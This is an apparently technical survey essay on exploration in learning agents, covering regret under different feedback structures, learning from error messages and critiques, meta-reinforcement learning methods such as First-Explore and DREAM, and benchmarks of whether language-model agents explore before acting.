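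When both coins were equally informative, the best policy was to choose the coin that looked better, and every rule in the family did so. When the agent knew that one coin was fair, the standard rule was too greedy and kept choosing the fair coin at beliefs where the optimal policy would have tried the other. The version with $\alpha = 0$ came closer to the optimal policy, and its regret grew logarithmically with the horizon, as the optimal policy's did. It also did better than the standard rule for most other pairs of coins, although for some it explored too much. The best value of $\alpha$ depended on the coins and the discount factor.

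The safe and risky arms show the same pattern. At a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to try the risky arm at once, but the standard rule with this measure of information pulls it with probability only 1/9. With $\alpha = 0$, the agent compares $0.4/H$ for the risky arm with $0.1/((1-\gamma)H)$ for the safe one, and picks the risky arm whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.75. This is exactly the threshold that Tannira and Bettencourt's condition gives, because a single pull reveals everything. Hirling and colleagues' coins give only noisy evidence, so even the rule with $\alpha = 0$ usually falls short of the optimum for them.

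## How the feedback an environment gives changes the price of learning

How much an agent has to give up to learn depends on what it sees after each attempt. Suppose someone has forgotten the combination of a three-digit lock. If a wrong guess shows only that the lock is still shut, finding the right combination among the 1,000 possibilities takes about 500 tries on average. If a small light also comes on beside each correct digit, the owner can try 000, keep the digits that light up, change the others to 1, and continue in this way. The lock then opens within 10 tries, and after 8 on average.

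Failed tries earn nothing at either lock and differ only in what they reveal. The first try yields 0.011 bits of information at the plain lock and 1.41 bits at the lock with lights. If each try costs a dollar and there is $100 behind the lock, the plain lock isn't worth attempting, because opening it would cost about $500 on average. With the lights, the owner would come out $92 ahead on average. *Rich feedback* means observations that show more than whether, or how well, an action succeeded, such as the error messages in the storage experiment.

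### What each action reveals about the others

*Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) analyzes how feedback affects regret in a general game. In each of $T$ rounds, a player chooses one of $K$ actions and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The environment fixes all the losses in advance, and they may make learning as hard as possible.

A *feedback graph* has an arrow from action $i$ to action $j$ if choosing $i$ reveals the loss of $j$ in that round. An investor who puts everything into one stock still sees how all the others did, so every action has an arrow to every action. A website that shows each visitor one advert gets feedback only on that advert, so each action has an arrow only to itself, as in the ordinary bandit problem.

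The lowest regret that a player can guarantee grows in one of three ways, leaving out logarithmic factors:

| Feedback graph | Condition | Growth of regret | Over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly observable | Each action reveals its own loss, or all the other actions reveal it | $\sqrt{\alpha T}$ | 1,000 |
| Weakly observable | At least one action reveals each loss, but the condition above fails | $\delta^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
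| Unobservable | No action reveals the loss of some action | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the largest set of actions that reveal nothing about one another, and $\delta$ is the smallest number of actions that together reveal every loss that isn't strongly observable. The last column sets both to 1 and ignores constants.

A player can do well without ever seeing its own loss. Alon and colleagues imagine a police officer who stands in a different place each day and later gets a report of all the crimes that happened elsewhere. The officer can't tell whether standing there prevented a crime, but the regret grows at the same rate as with full feedback. In other cases, a single missing observation makes regret grow faster. When a bandit problem has one action that reveals all the losses, regret grows as the square root of $T$, but it grows as $T^{2/3}$ if even one other action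 stops revealing its own loss.

The middle rate comes from having to pay for tests. Suppose one action always costs 1 and reveals all the losses, while the others reveal nothing. The player pays for $n$ tests and then sticks with the action that looks best. An average of $n$ noisy observations has an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. If two actions differ by less than that, the player may pick the wrong one and lose about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in every round. The total regret is then roughly

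$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is smallest at $n = (T/2)^{2/3}$, where it equals $3(T/2)^{2/3}$, or about $1.9\,T^{2/3}$. In a million rounds, the player should pay for about 6,300 tests and can expect a regret of about 18,900. Alon and colleagues' algorithm scatters its tests at random through the game, but it also makes on the order of $T^{2/3}$ of them.

Observing in Tversky and Edwards's game is a test of this kind, because it gives up the round's reward. Yet with a light that comes on 70% of the time, the best fixed plan is to observe only about 110 times in a million rounds. So few observations are enough because the player knows how strong the bias is. The $T^{2/3}$ rate applies to a player who must guard against every possible bias, including one only just large enough to matter.

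Feedback graphs are closely related to *partial monitoring*, a more general model in which an action can reveal any signal about a hidden outcome. Finite partial monitoring games fall into the same three classes, apart from some trivial and degenerate ones.

### When the informative action may be the right one

A spam filter gets feedback only on the messages it delivers, because users rarely check the ones it blocks. Researchers call this kind of problem *apple tasting*, after a buyer who can find out whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. As with the paid test, only one of the two actions reveals the answer. But delivering a message is often the right choice, and then the filter gets the information without giving up any reward. The regret grows only as the square root of $T$.

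Regret grows more slowly in apple tasting because a test loses less when the difference it has to detect is smaller. To detect a difference of $g$ between two actions, a player needs about $1/g^2$ tests. If each test adds 1 to the regret, the tests add about $1/g^2$ in total. In apple tasting, the test is itself one of the two competing actions, so it adds only $g$ when it is the worse one, and the total is about $1/g$. In both settings, the player can't lose more than $gT$, the loss from choosing wrongly in every round. Regret is therefore largest when the total from testing equals $gT$. With a fixed loss per test, this happens at $g = T^{-1/3}$ and gives a regret of $T^{2/3}$. In apple tasting, it happens at $g = T^{-1/2}$ and gives a regret of $\sqrt{T}$.

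In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) show that the result also depends on which mistakes go unseen. Suppose exactly one sender on an endless list is legitimate. A filter that learned the truth about every message, including blocked ones, could block everyone until that sender wrote and make only one mistake. A filter that learns only from delivered mail would block the legitimate sender forever if it did the same, so it has to let some unknown senders through. If it delivers their messages with probability $p$, then over $T$ messages it lets through up to $pT$ spam messages and blocks about $1/p$ legitimate ones before it finds the legitimate sender. The best choice is $p = 1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives about $2\sqrt{T}$ mistakes, or 200 in 10,000 messages. If instead exactly one sender is a spammer, the filter can deliver everything until the spammer writes, and it makes only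 one mistake.

Raman and colleagues prove that, without noise, the number of mistakes in apple tasting over $T$ rounds is either constant, of order $\sqrt{T}$, or proportional to $T$. With full feedback, the $\sqrt{T}$ case doesn't occur.

### When changing course costs something

Many agents also incur a cost when they change what they are doing, as when a company replaces its software and has to retrain its staff. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs*, charge the player one unit for each change of action. With full feedback, regret still grows as $\sqrt{T}$, but in an ordinary bandit problem it now grows as $T^{2/3}$, because the bandit player can compare two actions only by switching between them and is charged for each switch.

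Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues were the first to prove exactly which feedback graphs keep the lower rate. They are the graphs in which, for every pair of actions, at least one of the two reveals both losses. If a graph fails this test but each loss is revealed by at least one action, the rate is $T^{2/3}$.

An action that reveals every loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for regret to grow as the square root of $T$. Suppose three actions are arranged in a circle, and each reveals its own loss and the next one's. No action reveals all three losses, but the player can compare any two actions while using one of them, so the regret grows as the square root of $T$. Now suppose two actions reveal only their own losses, and a third reveals all three. To compare the first two, the player must either switch between them or spend time on the third, which may be a bad choice, so the regret grows as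 $T^{2/3}$.

Apple tasting keeps the lower rate, even though a player who has settled on the uninformative action must switch to learn anything. To achieve this rate, the player starts a visit to the informative action with a small probability $\kappa$ in each round and stays for as long as that action has done better since the visit began. A visit adds at most one unit of loss and two switches, however long it lasts. All the visits together add at most about $3\kappa T$, and waiting to start a useful one adds about $1/\kappa$. With $\kappa$ near $1/\sqrt{T}$, both are of order $\sqrt{T}$.

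### Feedback in words

An error message or a teacher's comment can reveal things that a list of losses can't, such as which step went wrong. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that never sees its reward and has to learn from text alone. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each a description of the problem that determines how much reward every action would bring.

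The theory assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set of hypotheses, and that the agent can work out the rewards any hypothesis implies and check whether a hypothesis fits the feedback. The feedback may be noisy, but it must be unbiased, meaning that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of such a problem by its *transfer eluder dimension*. Roughly, this is the length of the longest series of attempts in which, for each new attempt, two hypotheses that fit all the earlier feedback still predict clearly different rewards. The series is shorter when each piece of feedback rules out more hypotheses.

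They calculate the dimension for a solution with $L$ steps and $S$ options at each step, where the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The three-digit lock is such a problem, with $L = 3$ and $S = 10$:

| What a failed attempt reveals | Dimension, up to a constant | Average tries to open the lock | Most tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | $S^L$ | 500.5 | 1,000 |
| The position of the first mistake | $S \times L$ | 14.5 | 28 |
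| The correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 3.7 | 4 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |

The gain from knowing where the first mistake is grows exponentially with the number of steps. A fourth digit would multiply the average number of tries by ten for the plain lock, but would add only 4.5 tries for a lock that showed the first wrong digit after each failure.

This gain comes mainly from two features of the problem. It splits into parts, so feedback can confirm one digit while the others are still wrong, and its reward is unusually uninformative. If the owner earned a dollar for each correct digit, changing one digit at a time would find the combination in fewer than 30 tries from the reward alone. Verbal feedback can therefore save the most tries when the reward is all-or-nothing and the feedback shows which part failed.

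Xu and colleagues also prove that, by their measure, learning from feedback is no harder than learning from reward if the feedback always distinguishes between hypotheses that predict different rewards. Their algorithm, HELiX, discards hypotheses that don't fit its observations. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action. Otherwise it acts on the most optimistic remaining hypothesis.

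Like Thompson sampling, HELiX only takes actions that might be the best, so it would never choose to observe in Tversky and Edwards's game. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for that game either, because a bet whose result stays hidden can remain uncertain forever, which makes the dimension infinite. The theory covers feedback that comes with an ordinary attempt, but not feedback that the agent must do something else to get.

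In the experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Battleship and Minesweeper. With HELiX, the model suggested several hypotheses and a move for each, then scored every move under every hypothesis. It generally earned more reward this way than when it considered one hypothesis and one move at a time, and the advantage was larger in Minesweeper, where gathering information matters more. But HELiX used more computation per move. The experiments are evidence for HELiX's way of exploring, but they don't test the exponential gain over learning from reward, because both versions received feedback in words.

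### Training on error messages and critiques

Several groups have compared the two kinds of feedback by training language models. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common method that uses only reward. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. If all the answers fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that question.

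Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, also train the model on its failed attempts. After a program crashes, a copy of the model receives the program and the error message and computes how likely it would now be to write each token. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the copy receives that too. Training then moves the original model, which doesn't receive this extra information, towards the copy's probabilities. On 131 programming problems, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method (SDPO) and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO still beat GRPO when it reduced the copy's signal to a single number per program, so the content of the feedback helped even without a separate signal for each token.

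SDPO can also learn before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues ran it on nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, it found a solution in 53% of cases, compared with 42% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. Every attempt before the first success received zero reward, so only the error messages could guide training and improve later attempts.

The main result was narrower than it looked. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, point out that SDPO had been trained and tested on the same problems, with only some of the test cases held back. When they repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing, GRPO raised three models' scores on the new problems by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9. On the training problems, SDPO brought large gains that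 mostly carried over to the held-back test cases. The models had learned to solve those particular problems, which is enough for someone who needs one hard problem solved, but they had not become better at programming in general.

Critiques from another model have given better results on new questions. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with critiques and then tested its first attempts without them. One method taught it to give at once the answer it had reached after a critique, and the other taught it to predict the critique:

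| Share solved at the first attempt | Before training | Reward only | Learning from revised answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

Showing the model critiques during ordinary reward training didn't help its first attempts at the logic puzzles, which reached only 35.2%. Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, a control that the storage experiment lacked. Learning from revised answers then worked much less well, so the explanations mattered. However, the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed from a stronger model to a weaker one.

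*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions it still failed after reward training. The model corrected 7% of its answers when told only that they were wrong, and 55% when given a step-by-step critique. Using critiques in training raised its average score across eight tests to 47.1%, compared with 42.7% for the best reward-only method. But training with only the word "incorrect" as feedback already raised it to 44.6%, so more than two fifths of the gain didn't depend on an explanation. The critic also didn't have to be a stronger model. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when it learned from its own critiques and 68.3% with critiques from another model, compared with 63.8% for standard GRPO.

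### Feedback that is useless, unusable or wrong

Information gain describes what an ideal reasoner would learn from a message, but a language model may learn much less. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, trained a small model to write programs in an unfamiliar language, one attempt at a time. It solved 0.4% of the test problems before training and only about 1% after SDPO. They then had the model diagnose each failure in writing and keep a list of lessons and past solutions for the copy to read. With this method, it solved 36%. The environment gave the same kind of messages in both cases, but the model needed help to learn from them.

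Weaker models have particular trouble learning from feedback in training. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO reduced the accuracy of base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, to almost zero. Following an explicit comment seems to be easier. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a small model fixed 26% of flawed answers on its own and 53% with a user's comment, while a large one went from 70% to 89%. The small model gained more because it had missed more of the problems on its own. Even so, *Feedback Friction* (2025) finds that models often fail to make full use of outside feedback. The study ruled out overconfidence, familiarity with the data and the difficulty of the reasoning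 as causes, but didn't find what the cause was.

A model can improve after training with feedback without having used the feedback. Adhinarta and colleagues tested a method for mathematics in which a model learns from a copy of itself that sees a worked solution to the problem. The copy ran in a mode meant for long reasoning, while the model in training did not. Qwen3-8B's average on three competition tests rose from 19.3% to 33.1%. It rose to 33.2% when the copy saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% when the copy saw no solution. The model had learned from the copy to reason at length, and the solutions contributed nothing to the improvement.

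Feedback may also add nothing because the reward is already informative. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) trained models to write fast low-level code, with a reward that included the program's speed. Models that learned from the execution results scored 26.3%, compared with 30.4% for models that didn't. With only three runs and a spread of almost nine points, this isn't good evidence that the feedback did harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

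Wrong feedback can be worse than none. If a light on the lock fails once beside a correct digit, an owner who trusts it will rule out that digit and never find the combination, whereas an owner without the lights would eventually have found it. HELiX has the same weakness because it never restores a discarded hypothesis. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

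How much damage a false message does depends on how the agent uses it. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) uses comments to adjust an upper-confidence-bound method. In its analysis, each unit of misleading language raises the limit on regret by at most one unit. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) has the agent draw possible constraints from feedback and test them before committing to them. Such checks take extra attempts, though often not many. If at most one light can fail, the owner of the lock can test every digit twice, and a third time where the results differ. This takes at most 22 tries, including the one that opens the lock.

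## Why training on total reward can teach agents not to explore

Thompson sampling, information-directed sampling and HELiX are hand-written rules for exploring. An agent can also learn how to explore by training on many different environments. But Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found that training on total reward can teach agents not to explore, even when exploring would bring more reward in the end. Their agents learned early on that exploring lost reward, so they stopped doing it and never learned to use what it would have revealed.

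### Learning across environments

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent to adapt quickly to new environments. The agent plays several episodes, each a complete attempt, in an unfamiliar environment such as a new maze. Its weights stay fixed during these episodes, so it can improve only by using its memory of earlier ones. After the agent has done this in many environments, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the more rewarding behaviour more likely. An agent trained on enough mazes could learn to search a new one in the first episode and go straight to the prize in the rest.

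*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two ways researchers score these agents. One adds up the reward from every episode, so an agent may have to give up some of that reward to explore early. The other counts only the reward the agent earns after a number of unscored episodes.

Norman and Clune studied training on total reward and compared their method with three others. RL², one of the earliest, gives a neural network a memory that lasts from one episode to the next and trains it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. VariBAD adds a component that estimates which environment the agent is in. HyperX also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, with a bonus that shrinks to zero during training.

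### How the agent learns to stay put

The bandit with a safe and a risky arm shows how the failure happens. In a ten-round game, trying the risky arm first loses 0.3 on average and can add 0.1 in each later round. But the agent gains that 0.1 only if it keeps pulling the risky arm when it turns out to be good and switches to the safe arm when it doesn't. An agent with random initial weights doesn't do this, because its later choices don't depend on what it saw. It therefore gains nothing from the information, and pulling the risky arm just loses 0.3.

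Training on total reward therefore makes the agent pull the risky arm less often. It then sees fewer good results and has fewer chances to learn to stay with a good arm, the skill that would have made exploring worthwhile. Eventually it pulls only the safe arm, which is a local optimum, a strategy that no small change improves.

The agent could have avoided this without playing perfectly. If it always went back to the safe arm after a bad result, it would break even by staying with a good arm in a third of the later rounds. Below that rate, though, exploring lowers its expected total reward, so training discourages it. Norman and Clune expect the same failure wherever exploring gives up immediate reward and increases total reward only if the agent then exploits what it learned reliably enough.

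A drop in exploration during training is sometimes an improvement. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a game of ten pulls with two arms, one of which gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the first pull gives a reward, that arm has a 90% chance of being the better one, so there is little reason to try the other. Agents in training explored too much at first and correctly learned to explore less.

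### Two policies instead of one

First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit, and combines them only after training. The two share a small transformer network and differ only in its last layer. In each training environment, the policies take turns playing episodes, starting with the exploring policy. The exploiting policy uses the record of all the exploring episodes so far.

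Both policies learn by imitating their own best episodes. Training keeps an exploiting episode if its reward equals or beats the best exploiting reward so far in that environment. It keeps an exploring episode, whatever its own reward, if the exploiting episode that follows sets a new best. First-Explore can therefore keep an exploring episode that earned nothing but made the next episode succeed. Dodgson and colleagues' filter would have discarded that first episode.

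This breaks the circle because low reward no longer stops exploration. The exploiting policy keeps receiving records of exploration, which is random at first, and can learn to use them. As it improves, it gives the exploring policy a better signal of which episodes were informative.

After training, Norman and Clune choose how many episodes $k$ the agent should spend exploring. They test each possible $k$ on new environments without training the policies further. The exploring policy plays the first $k$ episodes and the exploiting policy plays the rest. Norman and Clune then keep the $k$ with the highest average total reward.

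### Three tests

The bandit test has ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always pays a fixed amount, so pulling it reveals nothing. The average payoffs of the other nine come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull adds noise. When the fixed arm pays 0.5, trying another arm loses 0.5 on average, but the best of the nine usually pays well over 1. An agent that knew the best arm from the start could expect about 149 in total. In a second version, the fixed arm pays 0, the same as the average of the others, so exploring loses nothing on average.

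Dark Treasure Rooms are grids of nine by nine squares with eight hidden objects. The agent sees only its own coordinates and has nine steps per episode and ten episodes per room. The value of each object is equally likely to be anywhere between a lower limit $\rho$ and 2. If the agent visits a new object and returns $n$ times if its value is positive, it can expect

$$\frac{2+\rho}{2} + n\,\frac{2}{2-\rho} .$$

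With $\rho = -4$, the first visit loses 1 point on average and each possible return adds a third of a point, so the agent needs more than three returns to come out ahead. With $\rho = 0$, there are no traps, and every first visit is worth making even if the agent never returns.

In Ray Maze, the agent navigates a random maze using 15 distance readings. Each of three visible goals gives +1 with 30% probability and −1 otherwise, and only the first goal reached in an episode counts.

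| Average total reward | Bandit, fixed arm pays 0.5 | Bandit, fixed arm pays 0 | Rooms with traps | Rooms without traps | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | – | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | – | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 | – | – | – |
| Upper confidence bounds | 116.8 | 116.1 | – | – | – |

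The strongest evidence for the diagnosis is how RL² performed on two versions of the same bandit. It earned less than half as much when the fixed arm paid 0.5 as when it paid 0, even though no other arm paid less. Four of its five training runs learned to pull only the fixed arm and earned exactly 50. The fifth must have earned about 80 to produce the published average. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds, whose exploration doesn't depend on training, did about equally well in both versions.

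In the rooms with traps, RL² and VariBAD almost immediately learned to stand still. HyperX moved more while its bonus lasted, then also mostly stayed in place, and training it for ten times as long made no difference. Even when $\rho$ was about −2.8, so that a single return visit was enough to break even, the three methods earned between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with 4.4 for First-Explore. In Ray Maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot. The maze had no version without penalties, so it is unclear whether they learned this because exploring was penalized or because the task was hard, but an agent avoiding the goals would behave this way.

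The evidence that two policies are the right remedy is weaker. First-Explore also differed from the other methods in its network and training procedure, and it beat them even in rooms without traps, so some of its lead probably has other causes. Its lead over Thompson sampling is also small. Norman and Clune report p-values below 0.00001 for every comparison, but with five training runs per method, their test can't give a value below about 0.008 if each run counts once. They presumably counted test environments separately, which ignores the differences between training runs.

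### What First-Explore leaves out

Norman and Clune acknowledge that their exploring policy is short-sighted, because its training depends only on the next exploiting episode. They give the example of someone who has four days to explore a plain and starts from the centre each morning. Walking outwards in a spiral covers as much new ground on the first day as searching one quarter of the plain thoroughly. But after the spiral, the explorer has to cross old ground every morning, while searching by quarters leaves a fresh quarter for each remaining day. Crediting an exploring episode with the reward from all later exploiting episodes might fix this short-sightedness.

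The agent also switches to exploiting after the same number of episodes in every environment, regardless of what it has found. Ray Maze amounts to a game of four episodes, in which an agent that always explores once and then exploits can expect at most −0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 0.5. First-Explore scored 0.47, close to that limit. The best possible strategy explores a second time only if the first goal was bad, and earns up to 0.64. Norman and Clune suggest training a classifier to determine when to stop exploring.

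A more serious problem is that training does little to stop the exploring policy from causing harm. Its own reward plays no part in its training, so penalties barely affect it. A kitchen robot trying out a new recipe might do things that injure someone, even if the reward function penalised them heavily. Norman and Clune propose adding a separate safety penalty for the exploring policy. This would again discourage some kinds of exploration, so the penalty would have to apply only to real dangers and not to ordinary losses.

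### Rewarding the recovery of useful information

Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) had already described a similar failure as a chicken-and-egg problem in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, although Norman and Clune call the one they describe previously unrecognised. A robot cook has a reason to look for ingredients only if it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it has found them.

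In this setting, only reward from later episodes counts, so the agent loses nothing by exploring in the first. Training could still get stuck, because the agent gains nothing from exploring until it can exploit what it learns. If exploring also loses reward, the problem is worse, because training then discourages exploring instead of merely failing to encourage it.

The DREAM method lets the exploiting policy learn without any exploration. An encoder turns each training environment's identity number into a code $z$, which the exploiting policy uses as it learns to earn reward. For example, the code might contain the locations of the ingredients in kitchen 12. A penalty on the amount of information in $z$ removes whatever the policy doesn't need, such as the colour of the walls.

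The exploring policy then learns to recover this code from what it observes. Let $\tau_t$ be the record of the exploring episode up to step $t$, and $q(z \mid \tau_t)$ the probability that a decoder network gives to the code after seeing that record. The reward for each step is

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid \tau_{t+1})}{q(z \mid \tau_t)}\right] - c ,$$

where $c$ is a small charge that encourages short searches. This is the information gained about the code, and it doesn't depend on how well the agent currently exploits. In a new environment the agent has no useful identity number, so it explores first and the decoder supplies the code.

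Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bandit in which one action reveals which environment the agent is in and the others reveal nothing. RL² gives the revealing action a low value at first because it can't yet use the information. It then rarely takes that action, so it learns to use the information very slowly. With $A$ actions, $M$ possible environments and $H$ steps of exploration, RL² needs more training samples than DREAM by a factor that grows at least in proportion to $A^H M$.

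In one test by Liu and colleagues, coloured buses lead to different places in each environment, and some environments contain a map. DREAM learned to ride all the useful buses, or to read the map if there was one. E-RL², a version of RL² that ignores the reward from exploring episodes, earned no more than an agent that never explored. Thompson sampling couldn't find the best strategy either, because it only rides the bus that would be right in one imagined environment. When they removed the penalty on the code, DREAM wasted its exploration on buses that didn't help it reach any goal. In a 3D test, the agent had to read a sign to find out which object to collect. Only DREAM learned to read it, while the methods that trained exploring and exploiting together learned to avoid all the objects.

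DREAM has to see the same environments repeatedly in training, because the agent can't use an environment's identity number until it has practised with it. Norman and Clune argue that this makes DREAM hard to use when every training environment is new, or when the agent should progress from easy environments to harder ones. First-Explore doesn't need identity numbers, but it has to learn exploration and exploitation at the same time.

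### Language models trained across episodes

Recent work with language models shows that training on total reward doesn't always suppress exploration. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on up to three attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection to guide the next one. Their training method, LaMer, credited each action with the reward from its own attempt plus the rewards from later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt further on. They trained the comparison model on single attempts with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO.

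| Share of tasks solved | At the first attempt | Within two attempts | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper, single-attempt training | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop (online shopping), single-attempt training | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles), single-attempt training | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
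| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |

In MineSweeper, LaMer's success rate was 8 percentage points lower than the comparison model's at the first attempt and 19 points higher by the third. If a success counts 1 at the first attempt, 0.6 at the second and 0.36 at the third, LaMer scores 0.60 and the comparison model 0.54, so trading early success for later success was worthwhile by LaMer's own standard.

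It's less certain that LaMer gave up early successes to learn. Both models trained on the same number of attempts, but up to two thirds of LaMer's were second and third attempts. It may have been worse at first attempts because it had trained on fewer of them. Its attempts were more varied than the comparison model's, which is consistent with exploration but doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

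LaMer probably avoided the failure mainly because exploring sacrificed little reward. A sequence ended at the first success, and a failed attempt mostly delayed the reward. The model's initial skill is a less likely reason. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved about as many MineSweeper boards within three attempts when it simply tried again (8.6%) as when it reflected on its failures (9.8%), so it wasn't yet good at using what it had seen.

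Other results for this kind of training are mixed. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards each episode for its improvement on the one before. Without discounting, these differences add up to the reward of the last episode, so early failures don't lower the total. With MAGE's discount factor of 0.6, the first episode keeps a weight of 0.4. Trained this way, the same Qwen model reached 100% on Webshop. With LaMer's kind of reward instead, training worked in household tasks, but on Webshop the model improved by only about 0.8 points from one episode to the next. This small gain could reflect the failure Norman and Clune describe, but it conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' own Webshop result, and a difference in settings could also explain it.

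Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, argue that a model can learn to explore from reward alone if tasks recur and it can remember earlier attempts. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, their Llama model scored 0.70 on three-armed bandits that lasted 30 episodes on average, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. When each bandit lasted only one episode on average, the model scored 0.04. However, it trained on records of random actions, so a reluctance to explore could not reinforce itself by reducing the supply of exploratory data. The bandits also had no guaranteed reward to draw the model away from exploring.

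A milder problem may remain when models generate their own training data. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five-armed bandits and tested it in 64 games of 300 rounds. Training on the bandit's own reward raised the average payoff per round from 0.79 to 1.01. The trained model never chose the best arm in the second half of 3 games, compared with no games before training. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm also had 3 such games, so exploration hardly collapsed. The highest count, 6 games, came from a model rewarded for copying that algorithm's choices rather than for its total payoff.

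Some designers now guard against this problem. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model that can consult a textbook, and warns that early in training, a model unfamiliar with the procedure may stop opening the book. It therefore adds a bonus for consulting the book, which shrinks over time but, unlike HyperX's, never reaches zero. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) includes an option to ignore the reward from exploring episodes, as E-RL² does, and finds that this helps with questions that take several searches. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) trains exploration with a separate reward.

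None of these experiments shows whether the full failure persists in language models, because none required the model to give up a guaranteed reward to explore. Chen and colleagues' bandit could test this with one added arm that always gives more reward than the average of the other arms but less than the best of them.

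## Whether language-model agents explore before they act

A language-model agent's training text usually covers places like kitchens, file systems and online shops, so the agent can act in a new one based on what such places are typically like, without exploring first. This works until a normally open drawer is shut or a command needs an unusual argument. In 2026, researchers tested whether agents look around before acting and whether they use what they find. Most of these experiments used small and mid-sized models, which did poorly at both. The strongest models of late 2026, however, learn the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

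### Looking around without a task

*Look Before You Leap* measures exploration by *Exploration Checkpoint Coverage*. For each environment, a program reads the simulator's internal state and lists what an explorer could discover there: places, objects, and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. If the list has $M$ checkpoints $c_1, \ldots, c_M$ and $\tau$ is the record of the agent's exploration, its coverage is

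$$\mathrm{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau],$$

the share of checkpoints it reached. An action counts only if the agent carried it out successfully.

Each agent was given no task and was told to find out as much as it could in up to 100 steps. The environments were the household tasks of ALFWorld, the simulated experiments of ScienceWorld, and TextCraft, where an agent makes objects from hidden recipes. The agent then wrote up its findings, and an untrained Qwen3-4B attempted tasks with those notes in its prompt.

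| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success rate with the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

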